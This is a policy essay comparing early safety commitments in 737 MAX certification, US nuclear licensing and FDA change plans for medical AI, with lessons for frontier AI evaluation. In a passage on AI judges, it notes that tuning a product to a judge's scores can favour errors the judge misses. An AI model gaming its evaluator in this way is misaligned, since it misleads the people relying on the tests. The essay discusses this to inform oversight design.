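The redesign made the pilot's response time much more important. The early version of MCAS would have stopped moving the stabiliser at 0.6 degrees, however long the pilot took to respond. The certified version would move it by 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing considered manageable, and by the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten seconds. Without the g-force condition, one faulty sensor could also set off MCAS in ordinary flight.

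Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case and concluded that extending the system to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. This has some basis in physics, since the force on the stabiliser grows roughly with the square of the speed. At half the speed, a 2.5-degree movement produces about as much force as a 0.6-degree movement at full speed. But that comparison assumes a single activation at a steady speed, so it leaves out cases where several movements add up or the aircraft speeds up while still out of trim.

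### What Boeing checked again

Revision C of the software requirements contained only the high-speed values, revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment had not been updated after revision C, and the reviewers saw no documented safety analysis of the later versions.

Boeing did have pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator after the redesign, and the rating stayed the same, according to a footnote in the NTSB report. But the tests had a serious weakness, because they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault would also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. An airline crew would therefore have several problems to diagnose instead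 of the one the simulator pilots faced.

Boeing's analysis of the sensors had a different gap. Its engineers had already rated the worst combination, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading, as catastrophic, so they didn't update the analysis when they added MCAS. They never worked out what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed, although a single false reading is much more likely than a double failure.

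The sensors were unchanged from the previous 737. The FAA's rules for modified aircraft focus on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect, so the sensors received little attention even though their readings could now move the stabiliser. Members of the review recommended that assessments also cover any part that affects a change. AI developers could make the same mistake when they give a tested model new tools.

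In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that pilots fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Attendees at a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was needed to deal with faulty sensor readings. Boeing later acknowledged that its reasons for discounting repeated MCAS activation were in an email and not in the formal certification records.

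On Lion Air flight 610, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after the captain switched off the electric trim. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of trim, then switched it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

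### The pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption from the start. In November 2012, two of its pilots simulated a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether to raise the rating from "hazardous" to "catastrophic", since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough, but Boeing left it unchanged.

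The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the slow response recorded in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that he first learned of the result while preparing for his interview.

One slow pilot in an unusual manoeuvre is weak evidence about airline crews in normal flight, but the evidence for the four-second figure was no better. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. It allowed one second to recognise the fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported this guidance, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

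The argument continued after the crashes. The South China Morning Post's *Boeing inappropriately coached test pilots* describes a Senate committee's Republican staff report on tests in 2020. A whistleblower alleged that Boeing officials had reminded pilots to use the trim switch before a test in which they reacted in about four seconds. Another pilot took about 16 seconds in a separate test.

### What Boeing told the FAA

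In 2013, a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. Boeing replies that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, called it new, and reported that it had been extended to low speeds. Boeing also says that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests.

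This reply and the criticism can both be true. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. The remaining information was scattered across documents that went to different groups. A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

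### Staged software approval and the missing rule

Aviation software has its own approval process, usually based on DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA. Before writing code, the manufacturer agrees a plan with the regulator. The plan describes the software, the severity of its possible failures, and how the team will develop and test it. The more severe the possible failures, the more objectives the software has to meet, from 26 for minor failures to 71 for catastrophic ones. Reviewers examine the planning, development, testing and finished product in four stages. At the end, the manufacturer submits a summary that compares the work with the plan and lists any departures and known faults. Medical journals could have caught many of the unreported changes in the COMPare trials if they had required a similar summary.

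This process checks software against its requirements but takes the severity rating from the aircraft's safety assessment. MCAS lowered the nose when its sensor showed a high angle of attack, as its requirements specified, so perfect coding would not have prevented the crashes. DO-178C requires programmers to tell the safety team about new requirements that arise during their own work, but the engineers who designed the aircraft's handling expanded what MCAS could do.

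Boeing needed a rule to reopen the safety assessment whenever an assumption changed. It kept its assumptions in internal documents separate from its main system for tracking requirements, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no obvious way for the company to check that they were still valid. With such a rule, Boeing would have listed the 0.6-degree limit, the restriction to high speed, the g-force condition and the four-second response. The redesign invalidated the first three, and the 2012 simulator result had already cast doubt on the fourth.

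The rule for reopening the assessment would have to apply automatically, because Boeing's engineers considered whether the redesign required a new assessment and decided that it didn't. The rule would also have to require repeating the analysis under the new conditions, including the warnings a real fault would cause. Dynamic safety cases provide for this kind of trigger, and approved change plans for medical software limit what a maker may change without another review.

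### Commercial pressure and delegation

Another reading is that commercial pressure and weak oversight caused the failure, and that the early assessment was a symptom of them. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and the House committee describes several efforts to protect that goal. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose authorised employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated both to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

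Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

This explains why so few people wanted to reopen the assessment, and a rule enforced by Boeing's own staff would have faced the same pressure. But the early rating also gave them a respectable reason not to reopen it. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. Better oversight might have caught the problem anyway. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer, and that delegation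 need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

The assessment was also less of an early commitment than it seems. The review's members had the impression that Boeing's hazard reports documented a design that engineers had already settled. The FAA received the hazard information only when certification flight tests were about to begin, too late to influence the design. The original rating may have been defensible for the first version of MCAS, which activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, but it was much harder to defend after the redesign.

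### What changed afterwards

The first safety issues the FAA (2022) lists for the MAX are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and leaves pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training.

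The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which comes close to the missing rule. Makers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. They must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether a changed system has become novel or unusual. It may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour. The weak point is that the manufacturer judges first whether a change is material, and in 2016 Boeing judged that extending MCAS to low speeds did not matter.

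The FAA's rules took longer to change. In April 2024, it required major manufacturers to run safety management systems, company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. In August 2024, it revised its rule on system safety assessments, more than 20 years after an advisory group recommended doing so. The revised rule states that no single failure of an aircraft system may cause a catastrophe. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019.

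Congress has already relaxed one of its own commitments. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Boeing could not grant itself this exemption and had to ask Congress, which changed the law publicly.

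## US nuclear licensing: approving a design before it is built or after it is tested

Boeing could decide for itself that a more powerful MCAS needed no new safety assessment, but a company building a nuclear plant in the United States needs permission to change the most important parts of its design, much of which is fixed by its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which grants these licences, has used both early and late approval, for whole reactors and for the electronics that shut them down. Its records show the drawbacks of early approval in unusual detail.

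### One licence or two

Under the NRC's older procedure, a company first submits a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then finishes the design while it builds. Later it submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence. The NRC can then judge the plant in detail, but the company has already spent most of the money. Serious faults are expensive to correct by this point, as at Sellafield, and even if there are none, a slow review leaves a finished plant idle while its owners pay interest.

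The newer combined licence covers both construction and operation. Before issuing it, the NRC settles a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each entry states what the company must check and what result counts as a pass. By law, the list must be "necessary and sufficient" to show that the plant matches its licence and complies with the regulations. The company does the checks and reports on each one, and the NRC reviews the reports and inspects a sample of the work. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion. For a frontier model, the equivalent would be an evidence plan with a strict decision rule, set early and applied once the results are in.

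Most of the criteria come with a standard reactor design that the NRC has already certified for any suitable site. Two projects, both using the AP1000 design, received combined licences in early 2012. The owners of one, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, stopped building in 2017. The other project, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, produced the first reactors to go through the whole process. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) reviews that process.

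The difficulties came in the ten years before the last step, which went as planned. Southern Nuclear, the company responsible for Vogtle, reported on 29 July 2022 that unit 3 had met all its criteria, and the NRC cleared it to load fuel five days later. In 2023, the NRC cleared unit 4 eight days after the equivalent report.

### What early fixing cost at Vogtle

By August 2023, the NRC had finished processing 195 requests to amend the two units' licences, about one every three weeks since it issued the licences. More than half of the requests also needed an exemption from the most strongly protected part of the certified design.

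The design had three levels of protection against changes. Southern needed both an exemption and an amendment to change the top level, and only an amendment to change the middle one. It could change most of the bottom level without the NRC's prior approval. The middle level contained too much. It included one entire document, so Southern needed an amendment even to edit that document's bibliography. The NRC eventually gave Southern criteria for deciding which changes to the middle level needed prior approval.

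Some of the acceptance criteria also caused trouble.

| What the licence required | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen to pressurise a tank for a flow test | The nitrogen system wasn't ready, and compressed air would have worked as well | Southern had to request an amendment and an exemption |
| A protective coating with a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot | One batch measured 99.88 | Southern justified the batch in a report, which the NRC reviewed |
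| Inspection of the sheaths on certain sensor cables, as installed, before fuel loading | Workers can install these sensors only after loading the fuel | The NRC removed the "as installed" requirement |
| A check on the barriers that control access by people and vehicles | Southern thought it had to check the layout, but the NRC also wanted proof that the barriers worked | Southern did the extra tests |

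The nitrogen requirement was needlessly narrow, and nobody could have met the sensor cable requirement. The NRC now recommends that criteria specify only the critical parts of a test and allow a tolerance where appropriate.

Committing early to a limit for the coating also made extra work for Southern. If it had chosen the limit after weighing the batch, it could have picked 99 pounds and nobody would have asked about it. Because the limit was already in the licence, the company had to explain a shortfall of about a tenth of one per cent. The explanation was probably a waste of time, but the same rule would have required one for a shortfall that mattered.

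Unit 3 started with 875 ITAAC and finished with 398, because Southern asked to delete duplicates and merge related items to cut paperwork. But Southern could not close a merged item until every part of it was finished, so some work completed early stayed open until near the end. The NRC had expected a merged report to take as long to review as all its parts separately, but it took about as long as a single small one. The NRC credits an earlier exercise in which Southern had explained how it planned to meet each criterion. Reviewers may also have looked less closely at each part, and the review times don't show which explanation is right.

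The NRC made a similar mistake when it chose in advance which ITAAC its inspectors had to examine. The construction schedule kept changing, and inspectors had to keep up with when those items could be examined. The staff now recommend inspecting a representative sample of whatever work is under way, which would give inspectors more freedom without changing the standard.

Roberts, in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, counts 143,000 inspection hours for the two Vogtle units by mid-2022, including preparation and travel. The NRC estimates that its staff spent about 1.4 million hours on the project in total, although it isn't sure that all of those hours were for Vogtle. At 1,500 hours a year each, that total equals about 75 people working full-time for twelve and a half years.

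Unit 4 took much less time to inspect and test than unit 3. Direct inspection took about 34,400 hours at unit 3 and 19,100 at unit 4, according to the slide version of the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*. A major test of the heated plant before fuel loading took 94 days at unit 3 and 42 at unit 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. Southern was building the same design twice, so some of the extra work at unit 3 came from building it first rather than from fixing the design early. Frontier AI developers seldom benefit from repeating a design in this way, because they usually change the design or training of each new model.

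### Keeping the work moving

Amendment reviews took an average of 164 days in 2013 and 250 in 2016. Managers then set a target of completing 90% of reviews within 180 days, and reviews became faster. Over the whole project, 63% of reviews took less than 180 days. The staff also created a faster route for simple corrections and used it to settle the problem with the sensor cables in 46 days.

For more urgent changes, Southern could file a preliminary amendment request to start work before the NRC finished its full review. If the NRC did not object, Southern could build the change at its own risk. It had to restore the licensed design if the NRC later refused the amendment or Southern withdrew it.

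Unit 3 ran into more trouble after fuel loading. Once the NRC finds that a plant meets its ITAAC, the ITAAC no longer apply and the plant's operating rules take effect, according to the NRC's basis document for unit 4. Those rules were written for a reactor that had been running at full power. Unit 3 had never started a chain reaction when workers found leaks and vibrations in its pipes, but the rules still required a change of operating state before repairs, which would have meant delay and more testing. The NRC granted two urgent amendments in early 2023. Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* describes one that took three days instead of the expected month. Southern then asked for unit 4's rules to take account of the lower risk before first start-up, so that it would not need emergency permission again.

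The NRC and the industry disagree about how much this delayed construction. The NRC concludes that it caused no unnecessary delay, because it almost always decided by the date Southern had requested. *Experience with Making Changes during Construction under Part 52*, a white paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argues that waiting for approval forced builders to reorder work and move staff, and raised costs. Both have an interest in their answer, but both may be right, because a company that expects a review to take eight months will ask for a decision in eight months, and the NRC can meet that date while the builders rearrange their work around it.

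Early licensing did not cause all the changes. Reuters Events quotes Jigar Shah of the US Department of Energy, who says the first lesson from Vogtle is to complete the design before starting construction. Engineers may still have many details to work out after a design is certified, and some of those details will conflict with what they have promised.

### Approving software before the tests

Many American reactors still rely on analogue equipment to detect danger and shut them down. Utilities have been replacing older systems with digital ones for more than 30 years, according to Nuclear News' *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (2021). But Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) explains that regulatory barriers largely prevented this for the most important safety systems. An operating plant already has a licence, so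 its owner needs a licence amendment to make the change. The question is when in the software's development the NRC should decide whether to grant it.

The NRC's interim staff guidance ISG-06 describes two routes to approval. On the older route, the NRC decides after factory acceptance testing, in which the vendor tests the finished system before shipping it. The owner submits plans and design documents first and test results later. Reviewers check that the vendor planned the work properly, followed the plan and produced acceptable results. The Diablo Canyon plant in California was the pilot project for the original version of the guidance. This route gives the NRC more evidence, but the owner must pay for most of the development before knowing whether it can install the system.

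The second revision, the NRC's *Licensing Process* (2018), introduced the alternate review process, in which the NRC decides once the design is complete but before the vendor has built and tested the system. The owner must use a hardware and software platform that the NRC has already approved, explain how it will supervise the vendor, and commit to finishing the remaining work under its quality programme. The reviewers also check the design itself for spare channels, independence between them, predictable behaviour, and different kinds of backup in case one fault disables every copy of the same equipment. According to the guidance, a good development process is no substitute for this review.

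The NRC can turn the owner's most important promises into licence conditions. Reviewers may also list matters for inspectors to check later, but they can't use that list as a reason for approval. This rule is worth copying because, without it, a regulator under pressure could approve almost anything on the grounds that inspectors will check it later.

If the design changes after approval, the owner may need another amendment. But a separate rule lets the owner make some changes without asking the NRC. The owner makes the first judgement about which changes qualify, although NRC inspectors can check it. Letting the company judge first is a weak point that the rule shares with the aircraft certification law passed after the 737 MAX crashes.

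### Waterford, Limerick and Turkey Point

Entergy used the alternate process to replace the core protection calculators at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, with Westinghouse as the supplier. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection of Westinghouse Electric Company Report No. 99900404/2021-201* (2021) describes the first vendor inspection under this process, in March 2021. Inspectors picked six system requirements and traced each one back to its origin and forward into the hardware and software documents. They found no significant problems, but noticed that the test plan did not make clear whether Westinghouse would repeat tests from an earlier version of the system. Westinghouse agreed to clarify the plan.

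That earlier version was at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, and Westinghouse kept many of its requirements unchanged. So before the tests, the NRC was approving an adaptation of a known system, which is much easier than approving a new one.

The NRC was still reviewing the application in May 2021, and the factory tests were under way by late July, so approval could have come at most about eleven weeks before the tests. The alternate process lets the NRC decide without waiting for test results, but in this case it can't have moved the decision forward much.

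NRC inspectors attended the factory tests, mainly to see how well Entergy was supervising Westinghouse. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Modification Inspection* (2021) requires this check only for systems approved by the alternate route. The inspectors found no violations of more than minor significance, according to the NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2021). But they had to postpone several checks until testing at the plant, because Entergy had not finished its audit of the factory tests and a security test plan was still incomplete.

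The inspectors also followed up a change to the acceptance criteria for one test, which measured how quickly the system responded to a temperature reading. Entergy had reviewed the new criteria and recorded its approval, so the inspectors could find a record of the change. They did not publish the reason for it or say whether anyone had already run the test against the old criteria. As with a pre-registered trial, a reader needs both facts to judge whether the change corrected a mistake or was made so that the system would pass.

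Constellation planned a larger change at its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where it wanted to combine three safety systems in one digital system. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* puts the cost of the wider modernisation project at $167 million. Constellation applied in September 2022. An application under the alternate process is supposed to be complete at the start, but the NRC accepted this one in December with more documents to follow. The NRC (2026) announced its approval in January 2026, more than three years after the application.

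Constellation (2024) lists the readiness of procedures, repeated rounds of design and changes in project direction among its lessons. Inspectors were examining Westinghouse's work on the system by May 2025, eight months before the approval, according to the NRC's *Vendor Inspection Report* (2026). So at Limerick too, the vendor was developing the system while the NRC was still deciding whether to approve it.

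The NRC approved the system before all the tests were complete, on the condition that Constellation finish testing and analysing how critical components withstand earthquakes, environmental conditions and electromagnetic interference. Constellation must do this before unit 1 restarts from the installation outage. In July 2026, it asked for a further amendment to fit the new system into the programme that sets how long equipment may stay out of service.

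At Turkey Point in Florida, the design changed during the review. Florida Power & Light applied in July 2022 to replace the plant's reactor protection and related systems. In May 2023, after reviewers had spent months on the design, the company told the NRC that supply problems would force it to reduce the scope, which affected documents already under review and others still to come. It asked for a pause in June (Florida Power & Light, *Request Temporary Suspension of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274*, 2023) and withdrew the application a year later (Florida Power & Light, *Withdrawal of Turkey Point License Amendment Request 274*, 2024).

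These projects are too few and too different to show which route is faster. Limerick's review was long, but it covered three systems and was the first of its kind. The inspections at Waterford suggest that approval before testing can work without obvious harm when the system is familiar and somebody keeps checking it.

### What made early approval tolerable

The engineers at Waterford and Limerick knew that their protection systems had to monitor measurements such as temperature and pressure, and act when they crossed set limits. Designers may revise the software of such a system many times, but its purpose stays the same. A frontier model has no fixed purpose, because its developer may decide after training to sell it for new uses.

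The NRC also had an established list of hazards and decades of experience with what can go wrong in a reactor, so it could specify before construction which tests would be sufficient. Frontier AI has no comparable list. A developer could commit to passing 875 tests and still leave out a test for a critical hazard.

The approved platform helped too, because Westinghouse could trace a requirement from the purchase order to a section of the software design. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the platform is its previous model and training method, but nobody can trace a model's abilities to parts of its design in this way.

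Frontier AI development also lacks inspectors like those in nuclear construction, although nothing technical prevents governments from providing them. The NRC stationed resident inspectors at Vogtle for years and sent others to Westinghouse. Government testers such as AISI examine some AI models before release, a much smaller role than following the work throughout training. If a regulator approved a model early and had no inspectors, it would have to rely on the company's account of everything that happened afterwards.

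Nuclear builders also have the advantage that a new reactor poses no radiological danger to the public until fuel is loaded. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2022), an industry group, gives this as a reason to let companies make more changes at their own risk before the NRC approves them. The argument is sound for a reactor, because if the NRC rejects a change, the company pays to undo it and nobody else suffers.

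AI training has no such clear line, because a model can do harm before release and the developer can't recover stolen weights. The developer would therefore need approval for its security and containment before training starts. For the model's abilities, the combined licence is a better guide than the alternate review process. Under that approach, the acceptance criteria would be set early, and permission to use the model would be withheld until the results are in.

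## Medical AI software: approving future changes in advance

Changes to the licensed design at Vogtle were exceptions, and Southern needed the NRC's permission for the most important ones. Makers of medical AI software expect to change their products, because a program that reads lung scans will probably improve if they retrain it on more scans. For years, a US maker had to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to an authorised device. It can now submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP, or change plan), which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

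### The law and the guidance

The FDA authorised the first change plans as early as 2020, according to the Covington law firm's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not expressly provide for such plans until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*), the FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later.

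Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The law requires them to compare it with the older device as the FDA first authorised it, not with a version its maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, changes could accumulate from one product to the next until a device differed greatly from anything the FDA had reviewed.

FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives the details. The agency reissued it under the same title in August 2025, with the same three-part plan.

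The first part describes the planned changes and how the device will perform after them. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining to improve accuracy, supporting another camera, or adding a patient's age as an input. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their acceptance criteria, and how the maker will tell users about an update. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

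The FDA also recommends including a rule in the protocol that if a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a test computer breaking down. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can seek to have seized.

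### One update from start to finish

Fibresolve, software from the California company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from some 200 others. The FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. The software's developers describe an update under that plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026).

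Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1.

The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Specialists had diagnosed each patient, using tissue samples for 94.7% of them, and 83 had the disease. The plan required sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies, to be significantly above 30%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears, had to be significantly above 80%. Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance.

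| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although the improvement is small enough to be chance. The margin is so generous that the worse version would also have passed if the company had replaced version 2 with version 1, as the range for sensitivity would have run from −9.1 to +1.2. A series of updates could therefore make the software steadily worse if the company compared each one only with the one before, so the FDA asks makers to compare a new version with both the original and the latest one. Fixed pass marks also help, because with 83 patients, a version has to find at least 33 of them to be significantly above 30% at the usual 5% level. If a second update also found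 three fewer patients, going from 34 to 31, it would fail.

The result also depended on which patients were counted. The software is meant for thin-slice scans, which 137 of the 300 patients had. In that group, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with a range from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the company could not have shown that it was above 80%. The plan applied the pass mark to all 300 patients, and because the company had agreed to this in advance, nobody could suspect it of picking the larger group after seeing the results.

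A more serious weakness is that these were the same 300 patients the company had used to validate version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions. The FDA asks makers that reuse a test set how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. For Fibresolve, one reuse may have done little harm, but by version 6 a pass on these patients would be much weaker evidence.

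### Changes outside the plan

The FDA gives invented examples of what a maker should do in different situations.

| What happens | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| A retrained intensive-care monitor gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects emergencies about as well as before, as planned | Releases it, updates the labelling and keeps records |
| Ventilator software improves as planned, but the maker had to judge it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol | Applies again |
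| The maker of skin-lesion software for doctors wants to offer a version to patients | Applies again |
| A retrained intensive-care monitor can predict an emergency before it begins, which nobody had planned | Applies again |

The last example is a capability surprise. Retraining did not make the monitor better at the planned task, but it gave the monitor an ability that the plan had no methods for testing. The maker has to apply again because it wants to advertise the new ability, which changes what the device is for. This works for medical devices because makers want to advertise useful new functions. A frontier developer whose model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking has no such incentive, and the skill is dangerous whether or not anyone advertises it. A change plan for frontier models would have to require developers to look for such abilities and return to review as soon as they found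 one.

The device maker is the first to decide whether a change fits its plan, as Boeing was when it judged that a more powerful MCAS needed no new safety assessment. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes made under a plan when the maker next applies. The maker sets its acceptance criteria with the FDA's agreement, but then tests the change against them itself and releases the updated software. At Vogtle, by contrast, the NRC had to find that the plant met every criterion before Southern could load fuel.

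### How many makers use change plans

Few AI devices have a change plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found plans in 30 (10%) of the 295 devices cleared in 2025. The apparent fall may not be real, because the two counts may have used different methods, but neither count suggests rapid growth. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* also found that most makers don't use change plans and called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

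One likely reason is that the FDA can authorise a device without its plan. If reviewers find problems with the plan, a maker in a hurry can withdraw it and still sell the product. Another likely reason is that a maker has to know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on a European proposal to introduce similar plans, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

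Existing plans vary in breadth and in how much of them is public. Beacon Biosignals may change almost any part of the algorithm in SleepStageML, which identifies sleep stages from brain recordings, as long as performance improves. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* found this permission in the device's public summary, but found less detail about other plans, including one for a Merit Medical Systems device. The FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must reach, though makers may leave out trade secrets. Summaries often omit more basic facts, and more than half of those for the 168 devices from 2024 did not report the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the data.

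There is little evidence on whether change plans make devices safer. The vendor IntuitionLabs, summarising earlier studies, says that about 5% of AI devices have had an adverse event reported and 5–6% have been recalled, mostly for software bugs. These figures cover AI devices in general, so they can't show whether devices with plans do better. They probably also miss gradual losses of accuracy, which *AEGIS* says are not reportable events and so don't appear in the FDA's adverse event database. Most devices also stay fixed after authorisation, so few makers have tested the system by changing a device repeatedly.

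### Generative AI

Change plans suit software with a narrow task and a right answer. Devices built on large language models often have neither. In August 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for comments on how to regulate these devices. The paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. It presents change plans as one possible way to manage some anticipated updates.

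The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics works for device makers, who would save money. Still, the argument is reasonable when errors show up one patient at a time and the maker can restore the old version. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone cause a disaster before anyone noticed a trend.

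*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Acceptance criteria are supposed to follow from a statement of what the device must do, but the FDA does not explain how to write that statement for a device whose outputs vary and may change continually. Frontier developers have the same difficulty with a general-purpose model.

Even a fixed pass mark may mean little if an AI model does the marking. Companies increasingly use AI judges to grade medical text because clinicians can't read it all. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three AI systems that write up medical consultations. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend fixing the judge's model version, prompts and scoring rules before testing. They also want independent tests of any product that a company has tuned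 to the judge's scores, because tuning can favour errors the judge misses.

A device maker that builds on another company's language model may also lose control over when its product changes, because an update to the model can suddenly change the device. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications.

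### A change plan for the next training run

A frontier developer could write a useful change plan for small updates to a model it has already released. For example, the plan could allow more training on refusing dangerous requests, as long as the refusal rate on a sealed set of questions falls no more than two points below that of either the original model or the latest version. The developer can test whether an update meets this limit and keep offering the old model if it doesn't.

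A plan for a new training run would fail at its first part. The developer can describe what it will do, such as tripling the computing power or adding harder coding tasks, but the FDA recommends that a plan also describe how the device will perform afterwards. For a frontier model, that would mean forecasting its abilities, and such forecasts have often been too low. The risk assessment would then fail too, because the developer can't assess the risks of abilities it doesn't expect. Assessing the risks of each change separately would also be hard. Developers usually change the data, the architecture and the later training together, and training a full-sized model to isolate each change would be extremely expensive.

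Requiring the intended use to stay the same would not help much either, because a general-purpose model has hardly any use that its developer could call unintended. A capability threshold could replace this requirement. The plan would cover further training as long as the model stayed below the threshold and its safeguards did not get worse. If the model crossed the threshold, the developer would have to go through full review again.

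The protocol would transfer best to frontier models, including its sealed test set, fixed pass marks and rule against releasing a version that fails. Medical device makers can rely on the release rule because a failed version does no harm until someone uses it on a patient. A frontier model can do harm before release, so even with a change plan, its developer would still need approval of security and containment before the training run.

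## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: thresholds set before the models existed

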